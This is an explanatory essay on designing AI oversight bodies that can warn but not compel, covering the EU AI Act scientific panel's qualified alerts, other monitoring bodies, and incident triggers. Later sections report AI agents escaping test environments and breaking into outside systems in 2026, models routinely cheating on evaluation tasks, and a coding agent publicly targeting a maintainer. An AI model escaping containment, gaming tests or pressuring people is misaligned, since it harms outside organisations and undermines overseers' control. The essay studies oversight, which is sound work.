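# AI oversight bodies that can warn but not compel: how to design their mandates

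## What a warning-only body is and why one is created

Governments depend on organisations that watch for danger and warn of it. Weather services warn of storms, health agencies warn of epidemics, and financial boards warn of bubbles in house or share prices. Some of these organisations can also give orders, but many have no power to fine a company, withdraw a licence or stop an activity, so they protect people only if somebody else acts on their warnings. Most public bodies that test artificial intelligence (AI) are in this position. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, looked at jurisdictions that host no developer of the most advanced models, and found eleven with a body that evaluates AI. Only one of those bodies, the EU's AI Office, could act on its findings.

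Under a warning-only mandate, which is set by law or agreement, a body's main power is to issue warnings, and it cannot fine, license or halt. The addressee is whoever a warning is meant for, which may be the public, a government, a regulator or a company.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System, run by the US space agency NASA, is one of the purest examples of a warning-only body. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others report things that went wrong. When a report describes a hazard, such as a defective navigation aid or an error on a chart, the staff alert people with the authority to investigate and correct it. According to NASA's *Program Outputs*, the system "has no direct operational authority of its own". In finance, the European Systemic Risk Board has overseen the EU's financial system as a whole since 2011. It can issue warnings and recommendations but has no binding powers over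 its member institutions, according to Banco de España's *European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB)*.

A regulator can compel. *Macroprudential supervision in Europe and the U.S* (2023) draws this contrast with the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which the United States created after the same financial crisis and which started out with the power to designate a non-bank company as systemically important. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), authorities that find an infringement of the EU's AI Act can require a provider to withdraw or recall a system, restrict its access to the market, order corrections and impose fines. In some circumstances they can also ask third parties to cut off the software connections through which customers reach the system.

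An advisory committee may also lack all of these powers, but it differs from a warning body if it answers only when asked. NASA's reporting system does both jobs. It sends alerts on its own initiative, and when a government office asks, it summarises the relevant incidents within a week or two. *ASRS*, NASA's account of the programme's first 25 years, calls these summaries quick response studies. A body that could do only these studies would have to wait until somebody else suspected a problem.

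Bodies that write periodic assessments work to a schedule. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change typically takes five to seven years to complete a cycle of reports, and representatives of 195 states approve each summary line by line. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that assessments of AI should stay policy-neutral, describing the science without prescribing what to do. A warning is narrower because it alerts a particular recipient to a particular danger that calls for a response, and it usually becomes less useful with every week of delay.

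Campaign groups can speak whenever and however they like. In September 2025, for instance, the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree on verifiable prohibitions by the end of 2026. Its signatories had no mandate to watch for danger, so no official had to receive their message, and nobody could have blamed them for staying silent. A body with a mandate can be blamed for failing to warn, so people may take its silence to mean that all is well.

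A body without enforcement power does not necessarily have a mandate to warn. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models that companies choose to submit and publishes findings. Schwab and colleagues describe it and its counterparts elsewhere as institutes that governments built for measurement. Each institute's remit determines whether it must, or even may, issue warnings.

### The chain from observation to action

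A warning protects people only if five things happen in turn: the body observes a sign of danger, it judges what the sign means, it decides to speak, the addressee hears and believes the warning, and someone with power acts. Meyer (2016), in *Over- and under-reaction to transboundary threats*, similarly divides the process into collection, forecasting, prioritisation, mobilisation and implementation.

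Each link can fail. Observation fails when the people who know about the danger do not tell the body. Judgement fails when the body misreads how likely or how severe the harm is. In the 2009 swine flu outbreak, Meyer writes, the World Health Organization correctly foresaw the spread of the virus but was slow to recognise and communicate that it was no more lethal than ordinary flu. The decision to speak fails when the body knows enough to warn but keeps quiet, perhaps for fear of being wrong. Hearing and belief fail when the message goes to the wrong people, or to people with a reason to discount it, such as the bank executives before 2008 whose profits came from the products at issue. Action fails when an addressee who believes the warning lacks the means, time or will to act.

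The accident that led to NASA's system happened after another airline had already warned its own pilots of the danger. On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514, approaching Dulles Airport near Washington in cloud, misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountaintop in Virginia, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place at night and discovered it only after landing. This was a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. The United pilots reported it to their company's new internal programme, and the company sent a cautionary notice to all its pilots. The warning was sound, and the pilots who received it could act on it, but United had no means of passing it to other airlines.

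Most signs of danger never become warnings, and in a system that works they should not. NASA counts more than 2.3 million reports to date and more than 8,150 alerts, or roughly one alert for every 280 reports. Meyer and Otto (2016), in *How to warn*, argue that research on conflict prevention counts signs and indications as though they were warnings, and then attributes the lack of response to a lack of political will. The same mistake is easy to make with AI. An institute that reports a worrying test result in a technical appendix has disclosed a sign, but it probably has not warned anyone.

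### Four outcomes, and the warning that defeats itself

On any given occasion the body either warns or stays silent, and the danger is either real or not. That gives four possible outcomes.

| | The danger was real | The danger was not real |
|---|---|---|
| **The body warned** | Justified warning | False alarm |
| **The body stayed silent** | Miss | Justified silence |

A warning that comes too late to help also counts as a miss. How many false alarms a body should accept to avoid one miss depends on arithmetic, values, and where it sets its threshold.

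The table is hard to fill in even when the danger is a physical event that anyone can check. In 2003, 76% of US tornado warnings were counted as false alarms. *False alarms and close calls*, which reports the figure, argues that this way of scoring misstates both the number of real false alarms and the skill of the forecasters. Under a strict hit-or-miss rule, a warning scores the same whether a tornado touches down just outside the warned area or the day stays calm.

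A warning about a danger that comes from people can change that danger, whereas a tornado takes the same path whether or not anyone forecasts it. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, discusses an example from the philosopher Roger Buck, who wrote about it in 1963. An economist forecasts a glut of wheat and a sharp fall in its price. So many farmers believe the forecast and switch to other crops that the glut never comes, and the price perhaps even rises a little. The forecast was sound when the economist made it, but it turned out false because people believed it. Harel attributes the effect to the reaction of agents, beings with goals who change their behaviour because they hold a new belief. Farmers, banks and AI companies, unlike storms, are agents or consist of people who are.

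This is awkward for anyone whose standing depends on a record of being right. *Critical Market Crashes* describes three possible outcomes of predicting a stock market crash, and the forecaster gets little credit in any of them. If nobody believes the prediction and the market crashes, critics attribute the success to luck. If everybody believes it, the panic causes the crash. If enough investors adjust in time, the bubble deflates gently and the prediction looks wrong.

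Let *p* be the probability of harm if the body stays silent, and *q* the probability if it warns. The warning was justified if *p* was high enough, given how bad the harm would have been, and it was useful if *q* was well below *p*. But once the body has warned, observers see a single outcome, which depended on *q*, and they have to estimate *p* by reasoning about what would have happened without the warning. Suppose an institute warns that a new AI model would help people build weapons, the company delays the release to strengthen its safeguards, and no attack follows. The warning was justified if the danger was real, but from outside it looks exactly like a false alarm. Meyer writes that judging any response to a threat fairly requires this kind of counterfactual reasoning, and adds that hindsight leads people to overestimate how much anyone could have known at the time.

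Conditional wording is a partial remedy. *Save 2050* (2026), a proposal for a worldwide prediction platform, recommends it for forecasts ("if no action is taken, then ..."), because people soon stop trusting a platform whose predictions repeatedly seem to fail. If people heed a conditional warning and no harm follows, the warning has not been refuted. But very little else can refute it either, so a body that always used this wording could defend any warning at all. Aviation alerts suggest a better approach, which is to name a present defect that others can check. If an alert reports that a chart shows the wrong altitude, the addressee can confirm the error by looking at the chart, whether or not an aircraft ever hits the hill. A body can earn credit for such warnings without waiting for a disaster.

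### Warning the public and warning an authority

NASA sends its alerts to officials and organisations that can fix the hazard. It also publishes a monthly newsletter, *CALLBACK*, which by the early 2000s went to more than 80,000 pilots, controllers and others. A pilot who reads about a confusing approach cannot change the chart, but can take more care on the next flight.

Public and addressed warnings also exert different kinds of pressure. A warning to a regulator or a minister puts responsibility on the recipient, who now knows about the danger and can be asked by an inquiry what they did if harm follows. Such a warning can be frank and include confidential details, but if the recipient does nothing, outsiders may never find out. A public warning brings pressure from customers, who can leave, and from investors and voters, who can demand an explanation. It also lets people protect themselves.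 But it can set off the panic in the second of those market scenarios, and it may reveal the weakness to malicious people.

In Sweden, a council of senior judges called the Lagrådet states publicly, before parliament votes, whether a proposed law is sound. The judges cannot stop the law, but a government that goes ahead anyway has to explain itself publicly. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) takes this as a precedent for a new AI body, which would read organisations' answers about who holds control and say whether they are convincing. Its power would be "to make going ahead without an answer visible". This is only a proposal, and the paper acknowledges that the body would depend on goodwill. It would dissolve if no laboratory or fund had taken part after two years. Other designs legally require the recipient of a warning to respond.

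### Why governments settle for a warning

States will often agree to nothing stronger than a warning. Enforcement would let an outside body give orders to their companies, and the most important AI companies are in two countries that regard them as strategic assets. Schwab and colleagues cite an analysis in which the think tank Chatham House argues that geopolitical rivalry rules out binding commitments for now. Countries without a leading developer must also govern models made by firms they can neither license nor tax. Even at home, governments tend to build the capacity to test models before they make testing mandatory. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluation and verification, of which six were in binding law.

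A government may also create a warning-only body to gain expertise. Much of the most current information about advanced AI is proprietary, as Pouget and colleagues point out, and many of the people able to interpret it work in companies and universities. A warning-only body lets a government use their judgement without giving them state powers. However, governments may feel no ownership of conclusions reached by scientists who work independently of them.

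Unsettled evidence is another reason to create a warning-only body. When it released the first report of its scientific panel on AI in July 2026, the UN (2026) said that governments need science to guide their decisions about AI, but that the science may settle only after the chance to act has passed. A ban or a fine generally has to survive a challenge in court. A body can issue a warning on weaker grounds, because a mistaken warning does less damage than a mistaken ban, though it still does some.

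One argument for a warning-only body is that people speak more freely to one that cannot punish them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, first ran a reporting scheme itself. The director of the later NASA system told General Aviation News (2012) that the FAA's scheme received no reports. The FAA could take away a pilot's licence, so pilots were unwilling to report their mistakes to it. *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* recounts that the FAA therefore asked NASA, a research organisation with no enforcement role, to receive the reports and remove the names. The NASA system opened on April 15, 1976, and now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month.

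That contrast does not isolate the effect of having no power to punish. NASA also promised confidentiality, and the arrangement protected people who reported from disciplinary consequences, except in cases of accidents and crimes. A regulator that credibly offered the same protection might have achieved some of the same result. The informants were also individuals with their own mistakes to report. An AI company deciding whether to show an unreleased model to a government institute has to consider trade secrets and legal liability, and may withhold the model even if the institute cannot punish it.

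The usual objection to any warning-only body is that the recipients can ignore its warnings. In aviation, the FAA funds NASA's system and has the authority to correct the problems its alerts identify. AI institutes often have no such partner. Schwab and colleagues observe that where the state itself does the testing, as in Britain and Japan, the evaluators cannot compel changes to a model based on their findings.

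How damaging this is depends partly on how good the ignored warnings were. In King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded*, Meyer asks whether scholars have exaggerated the quality of warnings and underestimated how hard it is for decision-makers to know whom to believe. Meyer reports that many early warnings of the Rwandan genocide, a famous case of apparent neglect, turned out to lack specificity or credibility, or to fall short of the basic criteria for a warning.

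## Warning powers held by today's AI bodies

Under the EU's AI Act, a panel of independent scientific experts can formally warn the AI Office that an AI model is dangerous. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and be built into many products. The panel cannot fine or stop anyone, but the AI Office can. Formally, this resembles American aviation, where NASA sends the alerts and the FAA has the authority to fix the problem.

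The panel has 60 members, according to the European Commission. Most work in academia, and all serve in a personal capacity for renewable two-year terms.

### The qualified alert, step by step

The Act calls the panel's warning a qualified alert. Under the Act's text, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel may send one when it has "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose AI model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level", or that a model meets the conditions in Article 51 for a model with systemic risk, a class on which the Act places extra duties. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), a model meets those conditions if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities when its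 training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (steps of arithmetic). On this second ground, the panel can tell the AI Office that a company belongs under the stricter rules without claiming that anything has gone wrong.

"Reason to suspect" is a low standard, since the panel does not have to show that harm is likely or has happened. But the panel must point to a specific model and, on the first ground, to a risk concrete enough to identify. If members came to believe that new models in general were getting harder to monitor, the concern would fit the first ground badly because it is not about any single model. The panel could still raise it in ordinary advice, but no deadline would require the AI Office to decide anything in response.

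*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (March 2025) adds detail to the procedure. Members may start preparing an alert at any time without a request, which makes the panel more than an advisory committee. The alert must give a contact at the company, describe the facts and explain the panel's reasons. Neither text requires an estimate of probability or a date after which action would come too late.

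Sending the alert requires a majority of the whole panel, or 31 of its 60 members. A member who doesn't vote because they are travelling or too busy to read the draft therefore has the same effect as one who votes no. The Commission says it requires this majority because an alert can have serious implications for the company concerned. How hard the majority is to reach in practice depends on the panel's rules of procedure, which must cover voting "through silence procedure". In such a vote, members normally count as agreeing unless they object by a deadline. If the panel could use that method for alerts, members who didn't respond would help an alert pass.

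The panel sends, corrects and withdraws alerts through a secure interface that the AI Office provides. Because the panel can fix a mistake without starting again, warning early is a little safer.

The AI Office then decides whether to use its powers. It can seek documents and information from the company, evaluate the model, or request that the company take measures. If it chooses none of these, it closes the alert. Article 90 provides only that the Commission "may" act, and neither text specifies what evidence would oblige it to.

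The office has two weeks to process an alert, counted from when it receives a complete one. At any point before deciding, it can ask for more information, and the alert then counts as incomplete until the information arrives. Suppose the panel sends an alert on March 1. The office asks a question on March 14, one day before the deadline, and the panel takes ten days to answer. Read literally, the regulation now gives the office until April 7, and it sets no limit on the number of such requests. The office may have good reasons to ask, since a panel working from public information will often have gaps in its evidence. But an office that would prefer not to decide can also use these requests to keep postponing the decision.

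Before the office acts, it must inform the AI Board, which represents the member states. The secretariat then appoints three panel members to advise on the measures, so the panel stays involved after a successful alert. If the office closes an alert, the panel could presumably try again with better evidence, though it would need another majority.

### What the rules leave out

Under a second procedure in the same regulation, the panel can ask the Commission to obtain information from a company. The two procedures are comparable, but the AI Office has to explain its actions much more fully in the less important one.

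| | Request for company information | Qualified alert |
|---|---|---|
| Support needed in the panel | At least one third of members | Majority of all members |
| Time limit for the AI Office | Two weeks from a complete request | Two weeks from a complete alert |
| Reasons for a refusal or closure | The office must give them to the panel | No express duty |
| What the AI Board hears | Regular reports on requests and decisions | Notice when the office is about to take measures |

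If the office declines to ask a company for documents, it must tell the panel why, but it has no express duty to explain why it closed an alert that a majority of the panel thought serious enough to send. Giving reasons would take little extra work, because the office has to evaluate the alert anyway. Without them, the panel cannot tell whether the office doubted the danger or lacked the staff to pursue it, and it gets no help in writing a better alert next time. The member states may not hear of the alert either, since the office must inform the Board before acting but not when it decides against acting.

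The public has no clear right to know about the panel's alerts. The regulation lists what the secretariat must publish, including members' declarations of interest, the rules of procedure and the panel's "opinions or recommendations" on its tasks, apart from trade secrets and similar material. The list does not mention alerts. A lawyer could argue that an alert is a kind of opinion, because the Act makes alerting one of the panel's tasks (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The opposing argument is that the regulation's provision on hearings mentions alerts separately from the panel's other tasks, but its publication list does not. Members could not simply release an alert themselves, because they sign a declaration of confidentiality and the Commission can dismiss a member who breaks it.

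There are fair reasons to keep some alerts private. An alert requires only suspicion, so publishing it could damage a company that turns out to have done nothing wrong. It might also describe a weakness that criminals could use. But neither reason requires the office to hide how many alerts it has received, or to keep an alert private after the danger has passed.

If at least three panel members ask, the chair may also request a hearing with outside parties to gather evidence, including evidence for an alert, and the secretariat must publish its conclusions. A small minority could therefore make a danger public without 31 votes, if the chair agrees and the secretariat organises the hearing.

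The pay rules also discourage alerts. Under the regulation, the Commission pays members only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so they aren't paid for alerts they prepare on their own initiative. Most members have other jobs, and an alert requires them to gather the facts, write the draft and persuade some thirty colleagues. Some will do it anyway, but the paid tasks compete for the same hours. Those tasks also concern whatever the office is already worried about, while an independent panel is most useful when it notices something the office has missed.

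The AI Office also helps to run the panel, providing its secretariat jointly with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service. The secretariat manages members' conflicts of interest and must agree to the rules of procedure. The Commission appoints the chair on the panel's recommendation. This closeness helps members get briefings on enforcement and learn what evidence the office finds useful, but it would be awkward if the panel ever wanted to warn that the office itself was moving too slowly.

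The office may share confidential information it obtains for the panel only with the member leading the task (the rapporteur) and the contributors, of whom there are normally two. If that information later supported an alert, most of the members voting on the alert would not have seen it.

### The UN panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created in August 2025, has a much wider audience and a looser remit. Its 40 members also serve in a personal capacity. The Assembly asked them to synthesise existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI in an annual report that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it. The panel issued a preliminary report in July 2026 and a brief in September.

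A body that is barred from prescribing policy can still issue warnings. The UN panel, for example, could in principle report that a particular kind of model had become dangerous and leave governments to decide whether to ban it, test it or do nothing. But the panel's remit does not specify any event that should prompt such a warning, and no government or company has to respond to one.

The panel's reliance on existing research is probably the greater limit. It does not test models and has no right to see companies' internal incident reports, so it will usually learn of a danger after others have published it. An annual report also does little to address the UN's own worry that the science may settle too late. Briefs are more promising because the panel can publish them between annual reports, and they are closer to warnings than the annual reports are.

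Some governments want more than this. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that Finland and Norway have led an initiative for an international body to monitor AI safety, which 20 other countries have signed. The EU has backed it, while the United States resists international regulation of AI.

### Who may publish what

Two national institutes have tested AI models before release under voluntary agreements with the developers, which gives them information the UN panel cannot get. They are the UK's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. Neither began with a statutory duty to warn the public, and both answer to ministers or officials who have interests in the AI industry besides its safety.

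How an institute gets access to a model largely determines what it can publish. In late 2024 the two institutes jointly published test results for Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. They had tested both models before release but published the reports only afterward, so readers could not object beforehand. In September 2025 CAISI published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It did not need DeepSeek's cooperation, because the company had published the models' weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves).

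An institute can warn the public most freely about models already in circulation, and least freely about unreleased models from its own country's leading companies, where an early warning could do the most good. If it publishes something a company considers confidential, it may lose access to the next model. It can still warn the company privately, which will sometimes be enough.

The International AI Safety Report has the opposite combination. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who also sits on the EU panel. About 30 governments back the report and nominate experts to comment on drafts, but the chair and writers have the final say, whereas the climate panel's writers do not have the final say over its summaries. The first full report appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Two short updates came out in the autumn between them because the evidence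 was changing too quickly for a yearly report to keep up. The writers need no company's permission to publish, but they work mainly from what companies and researchers have already made public.

So far, the bodies with the most freedom to speak have had the least access to confidential information. The EU panel falls in between. It can ask the AI Office to obtain confidential material, but it must keep that material confidential and address its warning to the office.

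### The summer of 2026

All these bodies soon had a real emergency to warn about when, in the summer of 2026, AI agents (programs that pursue a goal by taking actions on a computer) escaped their testing environments and broke into the systems of outside organisations. The timing was awkward for the EU. Bertuzzi's *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* (2025) had reported that the Commission would rely on qualified alerts to monitor AI models from August 2025 until it gained full investigative powers in August 2026. But according to the Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), it did not appoint the panel until June 1, 2026, so nobody could have sent an alert for ten of those twelve months.

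Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, was a victim of the security incident and the first to report it publicly, in mid-July. On July 21 OpenAI said that its own unreleased models had caused it, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (2026) reports that the company had been testing the capabilities of two models at the time. OpenAI's announcement reached everyone at once, and the immediate result was a demand for more detail. Two days later the FBI declined to comment and others called for "more transparency", according to Combs's *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (2026).

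In its first disclosure, on July 30, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had reached the internet during tests and entered the systems of three outside organisations. By September 9 it had disclosed a fourth incident. Its review that month, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, left out a separate case that UK government testers had reported.

Officials in Brussels reacted quickly, but in general terms. On July 31, senior Commission officials said that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks (Asharq Al-Awsat, *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems*, 2026). The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2. On August 24, Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said that the AI Act provides safeguards against hostile actors trying to exploit AI (Borak, *EU seeks to get ahead of AI risks with regulation, Virkkunen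 says*, 2026). No outside attacker had directed the agents in these incidents, so she was describing a different danger.

Two days after Virkkunen's remarks, OpenAI published a technical report on the breach. According to Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, the report showed that weeks before the breach the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. By Meyer and Otto's distinction, these were signs rather than the "warnings" of the headline, because nobody had turned them into a message that somebody else had to deal with. They were also internal to the company, so neither the EU panel nor the UN panel could have seen them.

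Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report summarised in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). On October 9 the panel held a special meeting with Virkkunen. According to the European Commission, they discussed the loss-of-control incidents, how far people can still monitor advanced models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. Virkkunen told the members that a first round of requests had already gone to the providers of the most advanced models around the world. The same day, Virkkunen called the existing rules adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

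Virkkunen said in a speech in Dublin on October 14 that the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked both companies in November for more information about the number of incidents, any effects in the EU, the changes each company had made, and reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The panel met in person for the first time on November 23 and was still working out the scope of its initial work on subjects such as cyber risk and loss of control.

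On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays that report and a more cautious statement from a Commission spokesperson, who said the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. A company that breaks the Act's rules for AI models can be fined up to 3% of its yearly sales.

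Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questions whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. The Act exempts research, and lawyers have argued that the exemption covers both incidents. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the escapes could still count as failures to assess risk during internal research. The answer also affects alerts, because the AI Office could close an alert about an unreleased model for lack of legal power, however real the danger. It has no express duty to give reasons, so it would not have to tell the panel why. A warning mandate can sensibly cover more than the recipient has the power to punish, because a regulator that cannot fine anyone can still warn the organisations at risk.

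### What followed the warnings, and what they caused

There is no public sign that the panel has ever issued a qualified alert. The European Commission's page about the panel, updated on November 5, mentions none. *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the Commission's account of the November meeting, describes the panel's part in the response to the incidents but does not mention an alert either, though it would have been an obvious place to do so. This is weak evidence, because the regulation does not clearly require anyone to publish an alert. The panel may have sent one that the office closed without announcing it.

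The AI Office did not need a public alert to act. It sent its requests after the companies' own disclosures and the resulting press coverage. The timing also depended on when its powers began, because it could not have used them in July. The first round of requests was out by October 9, so the special meeting that day cannot have caused it. The inquiry was already under way, though someone who looked only at the dates of the October expert meeting and the further questions to the companies in November might credit the panel with starting it.

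The European Commission states that since the special meeting the panel has contributed questions to the requests for OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies had to account for every case in which a model breached containment and explain what they had changed in their safety practices as a result. The panel influenced these requests through informal advice, without a majority vote or a two-week deadline. This suggests why members might rarely issue an alert. If the AI Office is already listening, advice is quicker and keeps relations friendly. An alert is more useful when the office is not listening, but that is also when the office's freedom to close it without explanation matters most.

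A formal alert might have made the response faster. Eighty days passed between OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 and the panel's special meeting. If the panel had sent an alert on August 3, the day after the AI Office gained its powers, the office would have had until August 17 to decide, unless it asked for more information. But the panel was then nine weeks old, and it would have needed 31 votes in the first days of August, before OpenAI had published its technical report on the incident. The voluntary exchange of documents may also have begun by then, in which case an alert would have sped up a process already under way.

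If the Commission opens formal investigations, they will come after the panel's questions, and the companies' answers may be among the reasons for them. To show that the panel caused an investigation, one would have to find a question that the AI Office would not have asked without the panel, and an answer that changed the office's mind. In its account, the Commission does not identify which questions came from the panel.

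## What should trigger a warning

Members of the EU's scientific panel decide when to start work on a qualified alert. Many older warning systems allow less discretion because they name in advance the events or measurements after which someone must consider whether to warn. A trigger is anything that makes a body consider a warning, while the threshold is the level of probability or severity at which it issues one. If thieves copied an AI company's best model, the theft could be a trigger even if experts then judged the danger too small to announce.

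A warning-only body depends heavily on triggers that go off early because, unlike a regulator, it cannot order a recall if it learns of a danger late.

### Five kinds of trigger

Confirmed harm is the easiest trigger to defend because few of the resulting warnings will be false alarms. Examples include the deaths and hospital admissions that people have linked to conversations with chatbots. The warning always comes too late for the first victims, which may be tolerable when a harm is small and likely to recur. But a warning after the fact is no use against a catastrophe that happens once. This trigger also requires somebody to trace the harm back to the AI system.

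A near miss can reveal the same weakness without the victims. Security researchers took less than three minutes to get into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million of the digital keys that let software log in to other services. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) rated the actual harm at 2 to 3 on a five-level scale, and at 4 to 5 if criminals had exploited the hole. An oversight body can't learn from near misses about dangers that cause harm without one first, and near misses often come to light only if people admit to something they could have kept quiet.

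A measured capability can serve as a trigger before anything has gone wrong. For example, if a model passes a set level on a test of how well it helps a novice make a biological weapon, somebody has to decide whether to warn. This works only for dangers that somebody thought to test for. Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of people without their consent at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. A test for catastrophic abilities would probably have raised no concern, because making such an image does not require very advanced capabilities.

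Gomez and colleagues call a continuing harm spread over many people a "standing condition". For example, they cite OpenAI's report that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Such a harm has no starting date, and its presence would trigger a warning every week. An abnormal change in its rate or severity is a better trigger. Banks treat fraud similarly, expecting some losses and escalating when the total exceeds an agreed limit.

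A trigger that goes off only when harm increases misses any harm that existed at the start. Its designers also have to choose between counting people and measuring a percentage. If the share of affected users held steady at 0.07% while ChatGPT grew from 700 million weekly users to a billion, the number of people affected would rise from 490,000 to 700,000, but a trigger based on the percentage would never go off. A rise in the percentage would also be ambiguous, since it could come from better detection or from troubled people turning to chatbots more often.

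The EU panel relies on expert judgement rather than a set rule. Experts can connect signs that no rule mentions. Before the summer of 2026, for example, the testing organisation METR reported that AI models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. An expert might have inferred that a model would eventually cheat by breaking out of its test environment, even though no single result had crossed a threshold. Hindsight makes that inference look easier than it was. Judgement fails when the experts are busy, divided or share the same blind spot, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a silent panel decided not to warn or missed the problem.

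### Eight criteria and ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues tried a set of triggers on real cases. They wanted to know when an AI incident should prompt an international response, which is a narrower question than when to warn, but their method suits both. They started from 27 considerations in AI laws and in the rules for fields such as health, finance and cybersecurity, and reduced them to eight criteria, which an assessor applies in order:

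1. Was AI a cause of the incident?
2. Does an existing legal exclusion apply, such as one for military uses?
3. Did the incident involve help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the theft of a model's weights, or a developer's loss of control?
4. Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? If so, the assessor treats them as one.
5. What kind of harm has occurred, and is it severe (level 4) or catastrophic (level 5)?
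6. Does containing it require countries to work together?
7. Has irreversible damage in one country had effects in others?
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness other developers or countries share?

The assessor uses the answers to sort each incident into one of three groups: escalate, alert or discard. "Escalate" means that countries need to coordinate a response. It applies if the incident meets the third criterion, even if no one has been harmed, or if the harm is at least severe and crosses borders. "Alert" means sharing information or offering help. It covers near misses that reveal a wider weakness and less severe incidents that matter to several countries. The assessor discards an incident if it fails either of the first two criteria or qualifies for neither escalation nor an alert.

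| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| Hackers linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code for espionage in several countries | Escalate |
| Grok users made sexualised images of people without consent | Escalate |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm across several providers | Escalate |
| Russian military intelligence funded AI-written fake news | Escalate |
| A pro-Kremlin network of websites planted propaganda for AI models to learn from | Escalate |
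| Researchers got into Moltbook's database | Alert |
| A coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Indian authorities disrupted an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly did not alert the authorities to a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |

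The espionage campaign was an easy case because it was a distinct event and the AI's role was clear. The Grok images and the psychological harm were harder because each image or conversation was too minor to count alone. The team rated both "escalate" only after grouping the incidents in each case under the fourth criterion.

Even then, the result is less certain than the table suggests. Neither case met the scale's written description of level 4 in any category of harm. Both scored level 3 in several categories, but the scale has no way to combine those scores. It also lacks good descriptions for distress, emotional dependence and loss of dignity. The team used its own judgement where the written rules fell short, and treated both cases as severe enough to escalate, partly because regulators plainly had.

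The discarded cases are probably the most useful ones for a warning body. The ricin plot was excluded because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part, which will often be true early in an investigation, when a warning helps most. The school shooting was excluded because the AI had not caused it, although OpenAI's systems had flagged the user's violent conversations. That exclusion is consistent with the first criterion, but a body that used these criteria to decide when to warn would have set aside a case in which a company allegedly had a sign of danger and didn't pass it on.

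The team compared its results with the EU AI Act and SB 53, California's 2025 law on advanced AI, and found four design patterns that lead to under-detection.

The first pattern is waiting for confirmed harm when the developer can see only the cause. A company may know that thieves stole its model's weights but never learn how they used them. Gomez and colleagues would escalate before any harm occurs if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the cause and the result. Their precedent is the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report any case of smallpox.

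In the second pattern, incidents are assessed one at a time, so harm that builds up across incidents is overlooked. European financial rules avoid this by requiring firms to assess computer incidents together when they share a root cause.

The third is a legal test that nobody can apply. One part of the EU definition refers to breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. To use it, a developer would have to list all the relevant obligations, work out what would breach each one, and find signs of a breach in its own data. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, suggest agreeing on measurable stand-ins before any incident. The European financial rules again offer a model, with thresholds such as 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption or a loss of €100,000.

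The last pattern is to treat a standing condition as an event. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria do this. They propose that companies first agree on categories of harm, then monitor them continuously, and then set a level of change that somebody must report. At present the companies measure different things. OpenAI counts users with certain risk factors. Anthropic studied 1.5 million conversations for what it calls disempowerment potential. It found severe cases in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, and found that they became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Nobody has set a threshold for judging whether that rise was abnormal.

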